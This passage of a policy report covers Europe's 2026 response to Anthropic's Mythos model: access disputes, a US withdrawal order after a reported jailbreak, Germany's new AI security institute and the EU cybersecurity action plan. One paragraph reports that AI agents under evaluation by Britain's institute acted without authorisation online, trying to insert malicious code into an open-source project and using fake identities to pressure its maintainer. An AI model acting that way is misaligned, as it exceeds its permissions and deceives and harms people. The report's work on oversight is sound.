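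Some of the demands involved legal duties, but these would fall on the organisations that use software. Faster NIS2 implementation would require power companies and hospitals to protect their networks better, but would require nothing of Anthropic. Only The Left clearly asked for control over the models themselves. Its Greek member Elena Kountoura said that models able to carry out attacks "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Anthropic was already restricting access to Mythos voluntarily, so such a rule would matter more for a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights.

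A weakness of rules on release is that the EU could stop a Chinese developer from offering an open model to European customers, but a criminal could still download it from a server elsewhere. Groothuis expected open Chinese models of this kind within months and wanted companies to repair their systems first. That priority was reasonable even for someone who supported stricter duties on developers.

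Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told MEPs that existing law gave the EU the tools it needed, but that governments had to apply the law fully. She promised a list of actions, which became the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

### Offers from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, was quicker to offer access. In the second week of May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister working for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Schaefer identified the model as a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity and reported that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, governments and businesses, and that its engineers would give briefings. The Commission publicly thanked OpenAI for the offer at a time when Anthropic was attracting complaints.

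By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, and ones unlikely to cause leaks or bureaucratic delay. Britain's institute had a record of such work, whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If Law was right, a government that wanted access would benefit from building testing capacity first.

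At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model. But the two sides had not yet agreed on how ENISA would use it securely, and an ENISA source said access was still unconfirmed (Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The offer would help the EU find software flaws, but because it went to ENISA and not the AI Office, it would not necessarily help the Office check Anthropic's own risk assessment.

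### The American order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5, to approved partners and put Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but stronger safeguards, on general sale. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

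Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to comply with the US government's directive immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the risk was small, because the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

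Allies received no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission had to take its case to the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter. The Next Web counted ENISA among the bodies that lost access to Mythos, but ENISA probably had only a promise of access at that point, since it did not begin testing the model until September.

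In late June, the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable to customers worldwide on 1 July. At the same time, and perhaps in return, the company promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported plans for a common industry scale for rating jailbreaks.

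The United States had no general law on frontier models, yet in less than three weeks its government took one off the market and obtained a promise of testing before release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has no right to approve a model before release. The US withdrawal order rested on a disputed finding and interrupted the work of the defenders Project Glasswing was meant to help, but it shows how much influence a government has over a developer on its own territory.

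### What the order changed in the argument about dependence

Until June, European politicians had mostly complained that Anthropic would not give them access to Mythos. The order gave them a different worry, that the US government could remove a model Europeans already used. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Other French politicians called for faster support for Mistral.

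The Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 14 June that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission saw the episode as another reason to strengthen European technology. The Commission also thought the EU's own AI and cybersecurity laws could help manage the risks. Nine days before the order, it had published a technological sovereignty package covering chips, cloud computing and open-source software. As DigiconAsia observed, the order made that package look more important, but the Commission had clearly prepared it for other reasons.

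Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected the idea that Washington had used a kill switch against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). The order's scope supports him, since it applied equally to a Japanese engineer in California and a bank in Frankfurt. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) considered it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone and used export controls because they were available. But a hospital that relied on the model would lose access whatever the government's motive.

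The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers pointed out that GPT-5.5 remained available and that few European public services depended on the leading American models. Switching suppliers was only a partial solution, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Building a European equivalent would be very expensive. AI Frontiers noted that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore recommended that Europe also host more data centres for American developers, so that those companies would have something to lose if Washington cut Europe off. Its other recommendations were better testing, enforcement of the AI Act and regular talks with developers before release. This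 programme combined all four kinds of support and was broader than what most politicians offered in June.

In Parliament, the Finnish MEP Aura Salla dissented. She thought that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. Fear of misuse supports this position more directly than it supports demanding access. But attackers elsewhere would not be bound by a European decision to go without the models, and European defenders would lose a useful tool.

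### Did European rules delay access?

In May, Jebelli had offered another explanation for Europe's difficulties. Jebelli argued that EU rules make it costly and legally uncertain to launch AI products in Europe, so companies launch them late or not at all. Because frontier models are now also defensive tools, on this view, rules intended to make AI safer leave Europeans more exposed to hackers. Jebelli blamed the AI Act in particular. Its most relevant provisions were not yet in force, Jebelli conceded, but uncertainty about them was thought to be enough to deter companies already.

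The duties on model developers already applied by then, even without fines, so Jebelli's mechanism is possible. A company could decide that the compliance work was not worth doing for a small preview with a few European users.

But Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous in the wrong hands and adequate safeguards did not exist yet. It kept the model from almost everyone, including most American companies, which had no need to worry about the AI Act. Schaefer reported that Washington also opposed wider access, on security grounds. Anthropic may not have disclosed all its motives, since it had reasons to avoid a public quarrel with the Commission. Still, the model's danger and American pressure explain who got access at least as well as European law does.

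Other cases also count against Jebelli's argument. OpenAI offered its cybersecurity model to the Commission and European businesses in May, under the same AI Act. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale to Europeans in June, although a general release brings more legal duties than a restricted preview. The American government then took the model away. Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, and its institute had tested Mythos from the start, yet the June order applied to Britain too.

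Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than five weeks after the Commission gained its power to fine developers. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes him crediting "constructive engagement" with the company, so there is no sign that the Commission had to threaten a fine. The new power did not deter Anthropic from granting access either. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency still did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

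Weakening the AI Act would probably not have brought access to Mythos any sooner. Anthropic would still have lacked the safeguards it wanted, the US government would still have objected, and ENISA would still have needed a secure way to use the model. Jebelli may be right about other products, such as those that the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms have kept out of Europe.

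## National AI security institutes, June to November 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Claude Mythos, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a note from CERTAIN, a German research centre for trusted AI. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that the German government at first had no access to the model. Germany also had no comparable body to test it. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create one, and the new AI Safety and Security Institute, or DE-AISI, opened in Berlin on 31 August. It gives Germany some public testing capacity but places no duty on the companies whose models it tests.

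### A decision by the National Security Council

The chancellor chairs the National Security Council, a cabinet committee that the government set up in August 2025. The Council took over arms export control at the start of 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). The institute therefore originated in a security committee, whereas digital ministers negotiated the AI Act.

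The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the Council's main concern was how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. The Council also wanted common standards with foreign partners. The institute is to examine laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and no other part of its mandate comes closer to lawmaking.

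Germany's digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). In its first phase it is a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing bodies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). For instance, the BSI might test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, while the Bundesnetzagentur might examine whether an AI agent stays within its instructions.

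The interior ministry was not among the listed recipients when the think tank KIRA lobbied for an institute in 2025, but a year later it was jointly responsible for one. The defence ministry does not share that responsibility.

### What the institute may do

famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) lists the tasks announced at the opening. The institute will evaluate capable models, analyse their effects on security, advise the federal government and build up German expertise. It will also work with European and transatlantic partners. Its staff were already in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and Britain.

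The government expressly ruled out regulatory powers for two reasons. A German body with its own powers over frontier models would duplicate the AI Office's work and might conflict with the AI Act. Developers may also be more willing to show unreleased models to scientists than to a regulator, a point industry groups stressed.

Pralle and colleagues also argue for a national institute alongside the AI Office. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the Union market, so a danger specific to one country may not count as systemic. If a model were especially good at attacking software that only German waterworks use, the German government would need to know about it even if the AI Office had more urgent cases.

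On 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the long-term organisation, staff or funding of Germany's AI security institute.

| Subject | Position in autumn 2026 | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | No regulatory role | How findings about a dangerous model lead to action |
| Scope | Security and safety of advanced models, with an emphasis on cybersecurity | How far to expand in the second phase |
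| Legal form | A virtual body within two existing agencies | Whether to create a federally owned company |
| Money and staff | No published figures | Both |
| Location | Berlin | Site of the second phase |

### How far beyond cybersecurity

The institute's scope had started to widen by the time it opened. In its announcement, the digital ministry cited recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control, according to famesystems. It also asked the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced models and to share security-relevant findings with businesses and civil society. Pralle and colleagues report that the ministry plans to add subjects and capacity in a second phase but has not fixed the limits.

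Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, wants the country's AI security institute to have a narrow remit. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* proposes work on offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, which are essentially the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks. Bitkom would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

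Bitkom's list would probably suit a small institute better, since a team of a few dozen people could not both test models for biological dangers and study automated hiring. But the narrow list leaves out harms such as discrimination, a weakness critics also found in the Code.

The institute would also have to decide which models to test. If it tested only those in the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, it could miss specialised models that are dangerous in one field. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that defining the frontier too broadly would overstretch the institute.

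Developers also have reason to want a clear answer, because a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the scientists who receive it could regulate the company two years later.

### Pay, budget and legal form

The British institute has £66 million a year, priority access to public computing power and higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. Bitkom puts the institute's staff at more than 250. Proposals for a German institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom asked for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It wanted the government to release the money in stages, as the German institute hired people with the right scientific reputation. Without that condition, the budget could be spent on filling posts quickly with whoever was available.

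The *Besserstellungsverbot*, the limit on public pay from which KIRA had sought an exemption, makes such hiring difficult because the institute would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry estimate that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

Like KIRA, Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a federally owned limited company (GmbH) modelled on the innovation agency SPRIND. SPRIND's law lets it decide for itself to pay above the normal limit when there are compelling reasons. It also lets the agency manage 30 per cent of its yearly federal allocation more freely, including carrying money into the next year. With the same right, an institute with €75 million could carry over up to €22.5 million. It could then postpone a planned study when an unexpected model appeared, without losing the money at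 the end of December.

A GmbH would not automatically have these freedoms. SPRIND has them because parliament passed a special law, and the institute would need something similar. A GmbH would not protect the institute from political pressure either, because the government would remain the sole owner, appoint the director and be able to issue instructions. Wählisch points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch suggests stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient results as safeguards.

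The public argument was often about the institute's location. Saarland offered to help with the rent if it came to Saarbrücken, Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. This is sensible because the institute may have to brief the Chancellery at short notice, sometimes with classified material. The institute opened without a photo call or ceremony, according to *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

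### Access without enforcement

Suppose an American company lets the institute test a model three weeks before release, and the testers find that the model can take over a well-defended hospital network without human help. They can warn the company and the German government, but they can't order the company to add safeguards, postpone the release or submit the model for another test. The AI Office may not have seen the model, and its powers are much weaker before release.

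An institute with no power over developers still offers a substantial benefit because it learns about dangers while there is time to prepare. The BSI could tell hospitals to install certain patches before the model went on sale, even if the company ignored every recommendation.

It is less clear how much the lack of enforcement powers helps an institute get access. Bitkom itself attributes the British institute's access largely to its competence, which also benefits developers, and OpenAI had offered its cybersecurity model to the AI Office, which is a regulator. Pralle and colleagues add that recent reporting on the British institute suggests early access may be hard to get regardless. An institute without such competence would probably gain little from promising not to regulate.

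Wählisch warns that an institute that relies on goodwill may soften its criticism to keep its access. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the safeguards adequate. A reader might take "tested by the German government" to mean "approved by the German government".

Developers must also trust the institute to test safely. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. According to Wählisch, the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered the incident itself and disclosed it. A German institute running similar tests would need continuous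 monitoring and tight limits on outside connections from the start.

### Sharing staff with regulators

Both agencies at the core of the institute have their own enforcement powers, the BSI in information security and the Bundesnetzagentur as Germany's central market surveillance authority under the law that implements the AI Act. A Bundestag committee approved that law on 10 June, two days after the Council's decision. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records the CDU/CSU's argument that giving the Bundesnetzagentur this role made use of existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The same reasoning supports building the institute out of existing agencies, but doing so creates a conflict of roles.

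Pralle and colleagues describe how the conflict could arise. A developer voluntarily gives the institute confidential test results, and staff at the Bundesnetzagentur see them and suspect a breach of the AI Act. The agency can then ask the Commission to use its powers over the model where that is necessary and proportionate for the agency's own supervision. By cooperating, the developer would have triggered an investigation of itself, so a cautious legal department might advise giving the institute only what the law requires.

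To prevent this, Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about individual developers. In the hospital example, the Bundesnetzagentur would learn that some frontier models could now break into well-defended networks, but not which company had made one. This separation is hard to maintain when the institute consists of the agencies' own staff, because they will still remember the test results when they return to their regulatory jobs.

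Wählisch worries more about the opposite failure, in which excellent research changes nothing. Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office must get involved, and when to inform the public. That conflicts with a strict barrier, because an authority can't demand corrections without knowing whose model is dangerous.

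A written rule could resolve much of this conflict by keeping ordinary test results inside the institute and sending results above a defined level of danger to the AI Office. Companies would know the rule before they shared a model. Some might still refuse to share, but an institute that had to conceal an imminent threat from every regulator would be hard to justify to the public.

### Who asked for the institute

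Researchers from the DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg made the earliest proposal, apart from KIRA's, to influence the 2026 debate. It is probably the broader design that Pralle and colleagues date to October 2025. CERTAIN summarised its guiding principle as "not to slow down, but to enable". Kevin Baum, a co-author, proposed an umbrella organisation with links to developers, industry, standards bodies and the authorities, rather than another isolated research centre.

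Bitkom's paper came after Mythos, when the government was already planning an institute. It argued that the government lacked detailed enough knowledge of frontier models. Bitkom wanted the institute to report to the Chancellery and the digital, interior and defence ministries, with the digital ministry in the lead. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the industry's major global companies. Its members have an interest in an institute that produces research and cannot impose fines, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

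The KI Bundesverband, an association of more than 600 German AI companies, moved towards an institute more slowly. In a letter of 7 May, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026) cited the British tests of Mythos to argue that Europe was unprepared. Their first demand was for German and European "cyber AI stacks", home-grown AI tools to detect, analyse and repel attacks. They also asked for a task force of experts from industry, science and the security agencies, research funding, and changes to Germany's cybersecurity strategy. In its lobby register entry of 29 June, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), the association asked for an institute and repeated the demand for these tools. By then the government had already decided to found an institute. The association's members might build the tools it recommended, so for them the security argument was partly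 a case for public investment.

The Greens, in opposition, proposed regulation and industrial policy instead. In *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2025) called for a well-staffed Bundesnetzagentur and for the whole AI Act to apply on its original timetable. In June 2026 the Greens put a 21-point resolution to the Bundestag's digital committee, again asking for more staff at the regulator. They did not request an AI security institute in either text.

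Their next motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* of 2 July (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), did not either, although it dealt directly with frontier models. It described the American export controls on Anthropic's models as a wake-up call. It asked for at least €100 billion in EU money for AI and related technologies over the coming years, and a full inventory of Germany's digital dependencies, especially in public bodies and critical infrastructure. The Greens, the party best known in this debate for defending the AI Act, thus took the June events mainly as a reason to build European AI. In September they also secured a Bundestag debate on AI regulation, for which speakers from several other parties thanked them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

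### Why Germany acted in June 2026

Germany had already endorsed a statement of intent to develop such institutes and connect them with each other at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Pralle and colleagues treat the June decision as carrying out that commitment. But the government took more than two years to act on it, so the commitment alone cannot explain the timing. It did give officials an agreed purpose and a group of foreign institutes to join.

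Like the earlier proposals from KIRA and the researchers, the government's design includes scientific work, excludes a regulatory role and uses Britain as a model. Officials could have copied Britain directly, so the resemblance does not prove that they used either proposal.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos explains the timing of the Council's decision better than the American order of 12 June, which came four days after the decision. The Council decided two months after the announcement and focused on cybersecurity, where Mythos had made the danger vivid. Wählisch traces the wider public interest in an institute to a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system.

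Germany's change of government in May 2025 also explains part of the delay, because the new government had to create both the digital ministry and the National Security Council. These bodies might have founded an institute in 2026 even without Mythos, since the BSI and the two ministries were already discussing the idea in spring. Most of the plan came from the earlier argument, but without the urgency that events added, a cybersecurity emphasis and a decision in early June would have been less likely.

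### France, Spain and Poland

France took this step without being prompted by Mythos. It founded its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in January 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit in Paris. The general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, runs the institute with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. French security officials therefore had a leading role more than a year before the German interior ministry did.

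Bitkom (2026) named France, Britain and the United States as the countries Germany was catching up with. The French institute, INESIA, is not a separate legal entity. Wählisch explains that it brings together four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. This design avoids the cost of a new agency but shares Germany's difficulty over roles, because INESIA's cybersecurity member, ANSSI, also supervises operators of critical infrastructure.

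Spain instead created a regulator, the AI supervision agency AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and placed it under the ministry responsible for digital policy. Unlike the German institute, AESIA can enforce rules on AI systems, but the AI Office remains responsible for the duties on frontier models. AESIA's power to fine companies, such as the makers of recruitment software, does not legally oblige developers to show it unreleased models.

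In Poland, too, the digital ministry took the lead. Its draft law of October 2024 proposed a Commission for the Development and Security of AI to supervise the market and promote the technology. Despite the word "security" in its name, the proposed commission resembled AESIA more than the British institute, because its main purpose was to apply the AI Act.

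## The EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, July to December 2026

On 7 July 2026, a month after Germany decided to found a testing institute, the European Commission published its own response to the alarm over Claude Mythos, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. It was the first EU strategy to connect the AI Act's rules for models with cybersecurity law and the Preparedness Union Strategy. The Commission promised to help European organisations obtain, test and eventually build models with strong hacking capabilities, but proposed no new duties for the companies that develop such models.

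The Commission reasoned that a few models, mostly from outside the EU, had the most advanced hacking capabilities, but that open models were catching up and would make such capabilities available to criminals. European defenders also needed the advanced models, but foreign companies and governments decided who could use them, often without disclosing their criteria.

The Commission considered existing law sound if governments applied it properly. The AI Act covers model developers. The Cyber Resilience Act, fully applicable from 11 December 2027, will require software and hardware makers to build secure products and fix flaws. NIS2 requires operators in 18 critical sectors to protect their networks, and DORA sets similar rules for financial companies. If a criminal used a frontier model to attack a hospital through its booking software, the model's developer, the software company and the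 hospital would each have duties under a different law.

The link to crisis preparedness is much weaker. The Commission wrote that all these laws contribute to the aims of the Preparedness Union Strategy and ProtectEU, but it gave civil-protection authorities no task of their own.

### Nine key actions

The plan has three pillars: making frontier AI safe and available to European defenders, preparing those defenders for AI-powered attacks, and building European AI for cybersecurity. Each contains three key actions.

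| Key action | Who leads it | Deadline | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU evaluation capacity for AI models | Commission | 2027 | Public testing capacity |
| 2. Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Access to models |
| 3. Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | A safe place to try out models for defence |
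| 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | Advice for defenders |
| 5. Better handling of software flaws | Commission, governments, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Faster repairs |
| 6. Pilot campaign for critical open-source software | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Staff and AI tools for the people who maintain it |
| 7. Grand Challenge on repairing flaws with AI | Commission with the EU's cybersecurity competence centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Support for European tools |
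| 8. Use of the EU's AI Factories (public computing centres) | Commission and governments | None | Computing power |
| 9. Training for cybersecurity staff | Commission, governments and industry | Last quarter of 2026 | Skills |

The Commission did not attach a budget to any of the nine and mainly listed money from existing programmes. By the end of the current budget period in 2027, the EU's research and digital programmes are to provide €200 million for AI-based cybersecurity tools and for protecting AI systems from attack. An EU venture fund was also preparing to invest €100 million in defence technology start-ups, and part of that could go to companies working on cybersecurity and AI.

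The second pillar contains the most immediate help. Much of the software in critical infrastructure includes open-source components, and volunteers maintain some of them. In the pilot campaign, ENISA would match such projects with sponsors. A national cybersecurity agency might, for example, lend two engineers and an AI tool to the maintainers of a component that hospitals use. Governments can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that normally help after large attacks, to scan networks for weaknesses before an attack.

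### The evaluation capacity

Most of the leading organisations that test frontier models before release are outside the EU. The Commission therefore plans a call for proposals to establish a European one, which must cover cybersecurity and may also study dangers in biotechnology. Its scientists would measure what a new model can do and test whether the developer's safeguards work. They could also warn authorities early about dangerous abilities.

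Developers would use the publicly funded evaluator as one of the independent outside evaluators that the Code of Practice normally requires. Developers must give the AI Office any report from an outside evaluator, so the results would reach a regulator. The evaluator would therefore have a more direct route to enforcement than Germany's institute has. If it existed and the Commission had published its promised criteria for evaluators, a company would also find it harder to skip outside testing by claiming that nobody was qualified.

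Developers could still choose another evaluator. The Commission also said that the body would not certify models, so a good result would not prove that a company complied with the AI Act.

The 2027 opening date for a European evaluator is another weakness. The Commission cited research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of hacking tasks models can complete without human help doubles within months. By 2027, the evaluator will probably face much more capable models than those that prompted the plan.

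### The Blueprint for structured access

The Blueprint is meant to guide developers who want to give European organisations access to a restricted model. It would set criteria for different kinds of applicants, including national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers, and explain how to identify them. It would also contain security rules to stop approved organisations from leaking the model's abilities to attackers, and a procedure for handling access requests. Developers could use the same procedure to tell Europeans in advance about planned access programmes.

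The Commission stated that the Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", but developers might still find it useful. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to spend time checking whether an unfamiliar Slovenian power company was real, competent and secure, and a common European procedure could do part of that work. The Commission also presented structured access as a way to reduce risk under the Code, which gives developers a reason to cite the Blueprint in their reports to the AI Office.

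The Blueprint should also include plans for what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government cut off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The Commission did not say what those plans might involve. It would separately explore buying access jointly with governments. A joint purchase might give Europeans more bargaining power, but it would not help if the US government had forbidden the sale.

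### The secure testing platform

The third instrument is a platform for organisations that already have access to a model and want to know whether it would help them. ENISA would run it with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, perhaps by upgrading a platform the Centre already manages. It would include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent cannot harm real systems.

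A hospital's technicians could have a model search a simulated patient-record system for flaws, then check whether the patches it suggests would break the system. They would supply their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. ENISA would decide who could take part and combine the results of different tests.

Users of this platform would measure how well a model helps defenders, while the similarly named evaluation capacity would measure how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. The Commission expressly ruled out using the platform to check whether a model complies with the AI Act.

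### The Commission's powers from 2 August

The plan itself is a policy paper and binds nobody outside the Commission. Its legal weight comes from the AI Act, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect less than four weeks later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it;
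- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- fine the developer;
- have the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

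The European Commission planned to use these powers only where technical talks with developers about compliance were not enough. The AI Office had been holding such talks since 2025 and wanted to continue them.

When enforcement began, the Office also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints about AI systems, and companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, to support its model testing. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

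### When a developer turns hospitals away

A hypothetical case shows how the three instruments and the legal powers would work together. An American developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in medical software. It gives the model to 50 American organisations but refuses a request from a group of hospitals in Portugal.

The hospitals turn first to the Blueprint. Healthcare is a critical sector under NIS2, so they would probably meet the criteria. An application that followed the EU's security rules might also reassure a developer worried about leaks. But the developer could refuse again without breaking any rule. The Commission could then propose a joint purchase with several governments, which might work if the developer had refused because small foreign customers were not worth the effort.

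The testing platform would not give them access to this model, because participants must already have access to any model they use there. The hospitals could bring an open model, or one from a competing developer, and see how many flaws it finds in their systems. For many hospitals this may be almost as useful, since their oldest systems probably contain flaws that weaker models can also find.

From 2027 the developer might choose the EU evaluation capacity to test the model. If the evaluators found that the model could take over a typical hospital network, they could warn European authorities, and the AI Office would receive their report. But the hospitals still could not run the model on their own software.

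The Commission's powers under the AI Act depend partly on whether the developer has put the model on the EU market. If it has sold the model to a bank in Frankfurt, for instance, the Commission can demand the test results, evaluate the model itself and require better safeguards. It could not order the developer to serve the hospitals, because refusing a customer does not breach Article 55. Withdrawing the model from the market, the Commission's most drastic power, would only take it away from the bank. If the developer has never offered the model in the EU, it can argue that the Commission has no power over it.

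The AI Office's complaint channels would not help the hospitals either, because they are not building a product on the model and have no AI system to complain about. They would have to rely on the plan's second pillar, which offers scans from the Cybersecurity Reserve and faster repairs to the open-source software they use. The Commission therefore has binding powers to limit a dangerous model in Europe, but it can use only persuasion and money to bring such a model to Europe.

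### ENISA's recommendations

ENISA published its own recommendations in July. It drafted them between early May and June, so they were not a reaction to the plan, but it promised to align them with the plan later (ENISA, 2026). National incident-response teams and the network of national cyber-crisis authorities commented on the drafts, so the text also reflects their concerns.

ENISA was more worried about repairing flaws than about finding them. One company told the agency that it had recorded about 80 publicly catalogued flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it started using frontier AI tools, the figure rose to about 500 a day. Such a company gains little from a model that is better at finding flaws until it can decide which ones to fix first.

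Patches also need approval. Large organisations often have a committee that checks whether an update might break something, which may take days, while an AI-powered attacker may need only minutes. ENISA thought some operators would have to let software install patches automatically, even though a faulty patch could itself shut down a service. This is a difficult choice for a hospital, because either an attack or a faulty patch could shut down its computers.

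The agency's main recommendations were:

- At EU level, to use NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act to ensure that developers assess and reduce systemic risks, and to consider common benchmarks for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models.
- For national authorities, to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses, require operators to confirm basic protections in yearly audits, and build the capacity to evaluate products that contain AI.
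- For defenders, to assume that attackers may already be inside their networks, and to aim to detect and respond to intrusions within minutes.

The benchmarks would address a weakness in the Code of Practice, under which each developer defines its own levels of danger. If every developer had to test its models on the same simulated networks, the AI Office could compare the results. ENISA wanted the AI Act's existing duties to cover models with advanced hacking capabilities, and did not ask for new legislation.

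ENISA also suggested that European authorities could use their data as leverage. Incident reports, malware samples and attack records are valuable for training defensive AI. With strong safeguards, governments could use them to support European models or offer them in negotiations with suppliers. The Commission's plan also envisages sharing cybersecurity data for European AI, but does not propose using it in negotiations.

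ENISA expected open models to match the most advanced ones within 9 to 12 months. If that is right, both European defenders and criminals will eventually get similar abilities without Anthropic's permission. The Blueprint would then matter mostly until open models catch up, while early access gives defenders time to repair their systems.

### European frontier models

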